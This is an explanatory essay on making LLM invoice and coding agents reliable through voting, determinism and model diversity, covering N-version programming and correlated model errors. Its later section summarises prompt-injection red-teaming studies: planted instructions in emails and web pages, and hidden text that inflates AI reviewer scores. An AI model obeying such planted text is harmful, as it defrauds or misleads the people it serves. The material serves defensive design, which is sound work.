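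The other assumption, that correct copies return identical outputs, is a basic requirement of PBFT and similar methods. Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić (2016), in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication*, also describe it as inherent in the standard approach. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, note that classical agreement works on values that match byte for byte, which language models do not supply. Three coding agents may write three different correct patches, and a voter that needs two matching outputs would reject them all.

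Honest disagreement can also make a vote unsafe. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision can be called bad. That may be true of battle plans, but one answer is usually wrong when the choice is whether to pay an invoice.

Xu and colleagues found this weakness in their own protocol. Eight honest agents voted on whether some evidence supported a claim, with five voting "insufficient" and three "support". Two malicious agents voted "support" to make it 5–5, and the published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the verdict most honest agents had rejected. Requiring a lead of at least one vote stopped such results in their tests, but only a lead of more than *f* votes guarantees that the winner would still be ahead without the faulty votes.

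Castro and Liskov offer two ways to handle values that differ between correct copies, such as the time on each copy's clock. The first is to have the primary propose a value and the others check that it is acceptable. An agent could use this to make several orchestrators adopt the same model output, but that doesn't protect them from a bad output unless they can check it. The second is to collect 2*f* + 1 values and have every copy apply the same formula, such as taking the median. This works for amounts but not for account numbers, which have no useful median. If at most *f* of the amounts are faulty, the median lies within the range of the correct ones. For example, the median of €14,800, €14,800 and €41,800 is €14,800.

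*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how far the classical guarantees apply to models that answer partly at random, and *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of models can fail to agree even within the 3*f* + 1 limit. Chu's survey credits Jo and Park (2025) with a formal proof about such agents, but their paper, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, contains no theorem or proof. It describes a system in which some models answer a question and others score the answers, and tests it on 100 exam questions. In one example, a malicious answer won although eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest. The honest evaluators' scores varied widely, ranging from 19 to 100 out of 100 for one correct answer.

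### Why the same request gives different text

A user can often turn off the randomness in a model's choice of words, but the same request may still produce different text. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010.

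A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the chip splits up long sums, as LMSYS explains in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In a passage that Willison quotes, Thinking Machines Lab attributes the randomness in outputs to the changing load on the server. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ruled out the chip as the source by showing that one multiplication, repeated 1,000 times, gave exactly the same result each time. A customer's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The differences in the sums are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows.

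Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a server deterministic only if the same model, setup, prompt and random seed always produce the same scores for every possible next word, down to the last bit. They tested vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, and their own program, Vosti. The tests varied the batch, how the server split up the prompt, and whether it reused earlier results. The table pools 784 comparisons per model. Cells with two figures show results for two versions of one component.

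| Program and mode | Identical scores, Llama 3.1 8B | Identical scores, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 36% | 10% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 100% | 27% or 57% |
| SGLang, default | 34% | 17% |
| SGLang, deterministic | 51% or 100% | 37% or 43% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% |

Different scores don't always lead to different text, so these figures overstate how often a user would notice. They do show that a mode labelled deterministic may be deterministic for one model but not for another. Qin and colleagues also give a machine-checked proof for Vosti, which assumes that some parts work correctly, such as the software that compiles Vosti's code for the chip.

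Determinism slows the server down. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's tests, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with deterministic code, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if one of 11 requests in a batch needs a deterministic answer, the whole batch's throughput falls by 56%, because all 11 have to use the slower code. Newer methods reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast code and pads the batches to control their shape, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the batch-invariant approach. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, though more slowly than the default modes.

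Only whoever runs the servers can use these methods, so a customer of a closed model depends on the provider to offer them.

### Unanimous and wrong

Determinism makes votes easier to count but removes much of the reason for voting. If one of three deterministic copies of a model misreads an invoice, the other two misread it the same way, and the vote is 3–0 for the wrong reading. Qin and colleagues make clear that their definition covers consistency, not correctness.

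Identical copies are still useful against faults that arise outside the model. Suppose three companies host the same open-weight model with the same deterministic setup, and one of them alters an account number. A byte-for-byte comparison exposes the change, and the two matching outputs outvote the altered one. To catch the model's own mistakes, the builder needs different models. Their wording will differ even if each server is deterministic, and they can still make the same mistake.

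A vote also does not check whether the input is correct. Lamport and colleagues state that their method can only ensure that all processors use the same input value, which may be meaningless. If a fraudulent invoice contains the attacker's account number, three readers that copy it correctly will all return that number. For important inputs, they recommend several separate sources, such as additional radars as well as additional computers in a missile defence system. The invoice agent could use the supplier register or a phone call to the supplier as a second source.

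## N-version programming and why independent versions fail together

Different models can outvote one model's mistake only if they make mistakes on different inputs. Software engineers had the same problem in the 1970s. Running three copies of a program on three computers protects against a hardware fault in one of them, but a bug in the program gives the same wrong result on all three. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed replacing the copies with separately written programs, a method known as *N-version programming*.

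1. One specification states what the program must do and fixes the format of its outputs, so that code can compare them.
2. Several teams each write a *version* from that specification without talking to one another.
3. All the versions run side by side on the same input.
4. A voter compares the outputs and uses the one that most versions return.

The vote hides a bug that affects only one version. Some engineers instead ran two versions and stopped operation when the outputs disagreed. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two such systems. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between two programs disconnected the slat and flap control. In the Gothenburg area, railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

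Some supporters also hoped to save money on testing, arguing that with voting, each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. All of this depends on separately written versions failing independently.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

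Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter the same bugs out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values per input with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average was 702 failures in a million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those.

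If the programs failed independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input would be one minus the chance that none fails and the chance that exactly one does, both calculated from each program's own failure rate. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, puts the expected number of these shared failures at 127. The observed number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

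About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. When three points lie on a line, the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults they had analysed, which involved both universities.

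Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson later reported that majority votes among three programs failed at an average rate of about 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million. (Each pair of programs belongs to 25 of the 2,925 possible triples, and 127 × 25 / 2,925 is about 1.1.) Littlewood, Popov and Strigini add in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some triples were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

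### The defenders' objections

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, disputed the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* in 1990.

The critics pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this counted faults, not the failures that matter to a voter. Two different bugs can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA papers reported no test of independence. NASA led a further experiment with 20 programs, in which Kelly took part and the development method was close to UCLA's. Its results were also inconsistent with independence, which is the best evidence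 that the 1986 finding did not come from careless methods.

The critics also called the programming casual and the 200 tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson answered that their students had tested the programs themselves before the 200 tests, and that the resulting failure rates were lower than any the UCLA group had published. Another study by Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind coincident failures. This makes sense if testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

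Critics also complained that a six-page specification left little room for diversity compared with UCLA's 64-page one. But the UCLA specification was longer partly because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which make versions more alike.

Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise a program could be perfectly reliable by always aborting. If two invoice readers return different wrong account numbers, a voter finds no majority and the agent pays nobody, which is safe, as Joseph's objection implies, but is still a failure of liveness. The distinction didn't affect the 1986 results because the outputs were true-or-false values, so two wrong answers to the same question had to match. A new vote on each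 value separately gave the same results.

All the university experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their problem, not that N-version programming was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that the most critical software needs.

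### Why isolation does not produce independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written in complete isolation can still fail on the same inputs. Of all the versions that teams might write from one specification, a share *t*(*x*) fails on input *x*. This share is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones.

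Now pick two versions at random. On a given input *x*, each fails with probability *t*(*x*), so both fail with probability *t*(*x*)². In use, the inputs vary, so the overall probabilities are averages over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

> P(one version fails) = E[*t*]
>
> P(both fail) = E[*t*²] = E[*t*]² + Var(*t*)

E is the average, and Var is the variance, which measures how much *t* differs between inputs. The last step follows from the definition of variance. If the versions failed independently, only the E[*t*]² term would remain. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task. Littlewood and colleagues explain that when one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail too.

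Suppose 2% of invoices have a layout that half of all possible readers misread, and no reader misreads the rest. Then *t* is 0.5 for those invoices and 0 for all others.

- One reader fails on 0.5 × 2% = 1% of invoices.
- Two readers fail together on 0.5² × 2% = 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% that independence predicts. In the formula, E[*t*]² is 0.0001 and Var(*t*) is 0.0049.
- At least two of three readers fail on a hard invoice with probability 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5. A majority of three therefore fails on 1% of invoices, as often as a single reader.

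The table varies the example. In every row, a single version fails on 1% of inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | *t* on those inputs | Both of two fail | Majority of three fails | Majority of very many fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.28% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 0.8 | 0.8% | 1.12% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

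Majority voting helps on inputs where fewer than half of the versions fail and hurts where more than half do. Eckhardt and Lee prove that if no input causes more than half of the versions to fail, a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single version. High reliability may still require many versions. In one of their examples, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough if versions failed independently. In another example, reliability peaks at seven versions and falls as more are added.

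Requiring two versions to agree can prevent more errors than taking a vote among three. In the row where *t* is 0.5, two readers disagree on 1% of invoices, and the orchestrator can stop and ask a person about those. This reduces wrong outputs from 1% to at most 0.5%, while a vote among three readers leaves them at 1%.

The model describes averages over all the versions that teams might have written. A particular pair may share all of its failures or none. Nobody can measure *t* for a new system, since that would take a large number of versions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that, in practice, two versions that each fail once in a thousand inputs do not make a system that fails once in a million. An engineer has to measure how often the combined system fails.

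### Making different inputs hard for different versions

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every version comes from the same kind of process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow for different methods, such as different languages or algorithms. Method A then has its own difficulty *t*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) for each input and method B has *t*<sub>B</sub>(*x*):

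> P(both fail) = E[*t*<sub>A</sub>*t*<sub>B</sub>] = E[*t*<sub>A</sub>] E[*t*<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(*t*<sub>A</sub>, *t*<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the two failed independently.

In the invoice example, suppose method A's reader misreads half of the invoices with one layout and method B's reader misreads half of those with another, where each layout makes up 2% of all invoices. The two readers never fail together. If instead 1% of all invoices are hard for both methods, both readers fail on 0.25%, half the rate for two readers built by the same method. A mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because *t*<sub>A</sub>*t*<sub>B</sub> is never greater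 than the average of *t*<sub>A</sub>² and *t*<sub>B</sub>². For a majority vote of three, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether developing diverse software versions is worth the effort. Airbus deliberately used different methods for the versions of its A320 flight-control software. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch errors in the requirements.

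### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

Writing many versions used to be expensive, but a coding agent can now produce one cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification and with agents in place of students. It used 23 models in five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 admission tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

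More than half of these, 27, never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. Using different vendors and languages did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both versions failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

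The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius were 8, the points would fit, but the faulty code would report that they don't.

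Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That fits a smaller group of faults, which arose because the specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle that gave different results because of rounding. It fits the circle fault less well, since the question has one correct answer and many versions used the wrong formula.

### One fault explains the result for triples

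Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 ways of choosing three of the 48 versions. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a majority vote of three, and 11,844 triples never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

A short calculation shows where the remaining failures come from. Suppose 18 of the 48 versions share one fault that makes them all fail on the same 419 inputs. A triple fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18. There are 153 ways to pick two of them, each with 30 choices for the third version, and 816 ways to pick three:

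> (153 × 30 + 816) / 17,296 × 419 = 130.96

If one other pair of versions shares 10 failing inputs, the average becomes 130.99 and 11,844 triples never fail, matching both published results. Voting therefore removed almost every failure except those caused by one widely shared fault. The table compares these results with those of the 1986 experiment, in failures per million inputs. The last column is calculated from each experiment's failure rates.

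| Versions written by | Single version | Majority of three | Majority of three, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 702 | About 40 | About 1 |
| Coding agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | About 0.3 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting improved them only about threefold, compared with about seventeenfold in 1986. That gain depends heavily on one program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for 56% of all failures. Without it, the single-version average is 173, and the same calculation gives between 123 and 136 for triples, depending on whether that program was one of the 18.

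Adding more versions to the vote would help only slowly, because 18 of the 48 versions have the shared fault, which is not far below half. A majority vote of five would still fail on about 111 inputs on average. Requiring all three versions to agree would help much more. Only 816 triples consist entirely of versions with the shared fault, so the average number of wrong outputs would fall from 131 to about 20, but the system would stop on roughly 1,000 inputs in a million.

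Choosing Codex would have worked better still, since none of its 11 admitted versions ever failed. But the admission tests could not have identified those versions as the best, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single task might contain one unusually tempting mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. The study excluded problems that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed, as well as programs that failed any of three basic tests.

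Nogueira and colleagues define reliability as the share of cases in which a program, or a group of programs voting, passes every test for its problem. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a majority vote of three and 0.91 for five. They then compared this gain with the gain expected if the versions failed independently. The table gives the fraction of that expected gain that three versions achieved.

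| What varies | Same for all three versions | Different for at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helps most, and asking one model in different ways adds very little. Some combinations of models work much better than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions. But achieving a large fraction of the possible gain does not guarantee a reliable system. Even the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone.

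Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation of the possible gain treats all tests in a group as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make versions fail together, so the shortfall doesn't by itself show that the models reason alike. To look for shared causes, Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. Different failure patterns can therefore make versions look more diverse than they are.

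The twelve models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Contest problems are short and precisely specified, which Nogueira and colleagues argue makes them a best case for independence, since real projects add ambiguity. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but repeated programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

### When diversity still pays

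Both 2026 studies tested programs that models had written. In the invoice agent, the models themselves are the versions, the prompt is the specification, and *t*(*x*) is the share of available models that misread invoice *x*. The same mathematics applies, but a builder needs to measure separately how often models give the same wrong answer.

Diversity is a good defence against one unusually bad version. In the June experiment, the worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst triple failed on 419. Diversity matters most when a builder cannot tell in advance which version is bad. If tests clearly identify a better model, that model alone may be cheaper and more reliable, so Nogueira and colleagues advise measuring the best single model first.

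N-version programming is also worthwhile if the system can stop safely when its versions disagree, as the Gothenburg signals and the invoice agent can. An aircraft's flight controls must keep working, so they need a vote or a backup.

For ordinary code, a builder can get much of the benefit of multiple versions before deploying the system. The invoice agent's payment rules, for example, are ordinary code that coding agents can write several times. The builder can run the versions on a million made-up payments, investigate every disagreement, and fix the faults. In the June experiment, 78% of the pairs of versions containing the circle fault had it in only one version, so comparing the two would have exposed it. In the remaining pairs, both versions had the fault and would have agreed on the wrong answer, so comparison cannot replace tests with known answers.

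Voting does little against a mistake that most versions make, and nothing against an error in the specification. Changing the wording or language, or adding another copy of the model, is unlikely to help much in such cases. Using a different source of information may help more. Littlewood and colleagues describe *functional diversity*, in which subsystems use different inputs and physical principles, such as aircraft instruments that measure speed in different ways. In the invoice agent, one reader could receive the text stored in the PDF and another an image of the page. White letters on a white background appear in the stored text but not in the image, while a digit that is blurred in the image may be clear in the text. If the two readers return different account numbers, the orchestrator can hold the payment.

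## How often different language models make the same mistake

A builder who has three different models read each invoice needs to know how often all three will misread the same one. Researchers have given many models the same questions and counted the shared mistakes, which the 2026 coding experiments didn't measure. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count.

### Three measures that can disagree

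- *Agreement when both are wrong* is the share of two models' joint mistakes on which they give the same wrong answer.
- *Pairwise error correlation* compares how often two models are wrong together with what chance would predict. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions.
- The *co-failure rate* is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong, whether or not the wrong answers match.

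For two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and error correlation *ρ*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give this formula:

> P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each misread 2% of invoices. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.04% of invoices. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 0.82%, about 20 times as many. If they return the same wrong value in 60% of those cases, 0.49% of invoices are misread but still pass a rule that requires the two models to agree.

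The formula works only for pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations do not determine the co-failure rate of three or more models. The table adapts the example in the proof to four equally common types of invoice.

| Invoice type | Pool A: readers that are wrong | Pool B: readers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
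| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both pools, each reader is wrong on half of the invoices and any two readers are both wrong on a quarter, so the correlation between any two readers' errors is 0. But the co-failure rate, the share of invoices that every reader gets wrong, is 0% in pool A and 25% in pool B.

A low co-failure rate doesn't make voting safe either. Most readers are wrong on three quarters of the invoices in pool A, but on only one quarter in pool B. The co-failure rate shows how well a perfect chooser could do with the models' answers, and a majority vote can do much worse.

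### More accurate models share more wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using results from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

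When two models are both wrong, they can easily choose the same answer more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The reason they agree doesn't matter in a vote, since two matching wrong answers outvote one right answer.

More accurate models were more likely to agree on wrong answers. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7, and a shared architecture added 8. A likely explanation is that weak models make many random mistakes, which seldom match, while the mistakes strong models still make are on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

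Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### A ceiling on every vote

Suppose all three readers return a wrong account number. A voter that picks one of their answers must then pick a wrong one. The same is true of a *selector*, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. (Many papers call selectors routers, but they are not the API routers that forward traffic.) Chen writes the co-failure rate as *β* and derives two limits:

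> Accuracy of any vote or selector ≤ 1 − *β*
>
> Largest gain over the best single model = share of questions that model gets wrong − *β*

The limits don't apply to a system that writes a new answer. They also concern whether the system gets the right answer, not whether it prevents harm. Even if all the readers are wrong, they may disagree with each other, which would stop the payment.

Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 providers. GPQA, in the table, is a set of graduate-level science questions.

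| Test | Models | All models wrong | Co-failure rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard, harder problems | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

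On MATH-500, the best single model answered 83.6% of the problems correctly, so no vote or selector could have gained more than 11.2 points.

Pairwise correlations on MATH-500 suggest that all the language models fail together much less often than they do. Chen fitted a standard statistical model in which one smoothly varying level of difficulty affects every language model. It matched the average pairwise correlation but predicted that all 67 models would fail on only 2.1% of problems. A version that matched each pair separately predicted 2.3%. The measured rate was about 2.5 times the first prediction, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 3.4. The predicted and measured rates agreed for pools of two models, but the gap widened as the pools grew. A small group of problems that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern, because adding models makes a shared failure less likely only on the other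 problems.

Putting the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers into the same statistical model gives an incorrect prediction of 0.16% and an apparent 32-fold gap. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version.

All the MATH-500 results depend on 17 problems, so the true co-failure rate is lower if the official answers to a few of them are wrong. Chen also left out special reasoning variants, which would probably miss fewer of these problems. However, removing models from a pool cannot lower its co-failure rate, so a builder who buys three of the 67 models would have a rate of at least 5.2% on the same problems.

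When Chen removed the answer options from GPQA questions that the multiple-choice test had also used, the co-failure rate rose from zero to 12.7%. Lucky guesses explain part of the difference. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the chance that 18 independent guesses all miss is about 0.6%. An invoice reader has no list of options to guess from when it extracts an account number, so the free-response figure is more relevant there.

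That figure is also less certain, because five language models had to grade the answers. Counting an answer as right if any grader accepted it lowers the rate to 3.8%, while requiring all five to accept it raises the rate to 24.1%. The 79 questions are the ones all 18 models answered in full, and the others appeared to be harder.

### Why a vote can lose to the best model

At least one of the 15 models correctly answered 98.4% of the Colombian law questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap to shared errors. Weak models are probably another cause, since the lowest-scoring one got 57.7% and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost 10 points above their average, so it would have helped a builder who couldn't tell which model was best.

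The 1.6% co-failure rate in that test comes from five questions, several of which were unfair. One required a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested legal doctrine.

Chen tested all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, a majority vote was 2 points less accurate than the trio's best member on an easy mix of questions and 10 points less accurate on a harder set. Four selectors, which choose a model to answer each question, gave almost no improvement or made results worse. One of them, a language model given a description of each candidate, sent every question to the same model.

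Voting did help when the models were about equally accurate. A vote among three such models beat a vote among three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Panels of models also judge outputs that other models have produced. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the most common choice among 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel of *k*:

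> Effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that average correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same wrong verdict on 29 of the 51, so 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong.

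Some of these errors may be defensible, because people also disagree about many of the pairs. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with fixed right answers. Rewording the prompt changed little, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. Since the formula uses only pairwise correlations, it can't replace a direct count of joint failures.

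When a language model judges another model's answer and makes the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than expected. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

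Under this formula, accuracy matters as much as diversity. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces how often both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering both error rates to 8% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 has the same effect.

### One hostile text against several models

Correlations measured on ordinary questions are little guide to how often models fail together under attack, because an attacker can search for an input that fools several models at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models by planting instructions in material such as emails, files and web pages. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models.

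The 44 attack texts that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Texts that had worked on other models rarely worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B never did, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. One template, with minimal changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. These rates may be somewhat high because contestants could take a text that had worked on one model and adapt it for another.

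*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. Injections that succeeded against GPT-5 also succeeded against other models 82.5% of the time on average.

This asymmetry affects the choice of replicas. If the invoice agent accepts any account number that two of three readers return, adding two weak readers to a strong one can make the agent easier to defraud, because the attacker's text then only has to fool the two weak ones. If all three must agree, the text still has to fool the strong reader.

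Some attacks that work on one model often fail on others. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings of text that a program had optimised against one small Qwen model. The strings succeeded roughly 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models but mostly failed on models from other families. In tests of AI paper reviewers, *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found that hidden text written by GPT-5 raised scores from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek by 2.2 to 2.7 points, while blunter commands that worked on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15.

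However, an attacker can vary the text. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a model to write injections against GPT-5.6 Terra, and without further training that model had some success against all six other models tested. Using different model families therefore offers some protection against narrowly optimised strings but much less against an attacker who adapts.

### Replicas that count as one fault

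A vote of three survives one fault only if that fault cannot reach two of the readers.

| Three readers | Possible single fault | Readers it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| One model, called three times | Systematic error or hidden behaviour in its weights | 3 |
| Three models through one API router | The router alters outputs | 3 |
| Two models through one router, one connected directly | The router alters outputs | 2, still a majority |
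| Three models on separate routes, reading the same PDF | An injection that transfers | Up to 3 |

No two of the three readers may therefore share a router, provider or set of weights. Chen used OpenRouter to reach every model tested, as did Manrique and colleagues. This is convenient for a benchmark, but in an agent it would give one company control of every vote.

A model can give the same answer on most repeated calls and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to each question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A few of these questions may have incorrect official answers, but hardly enough to explain that rate.

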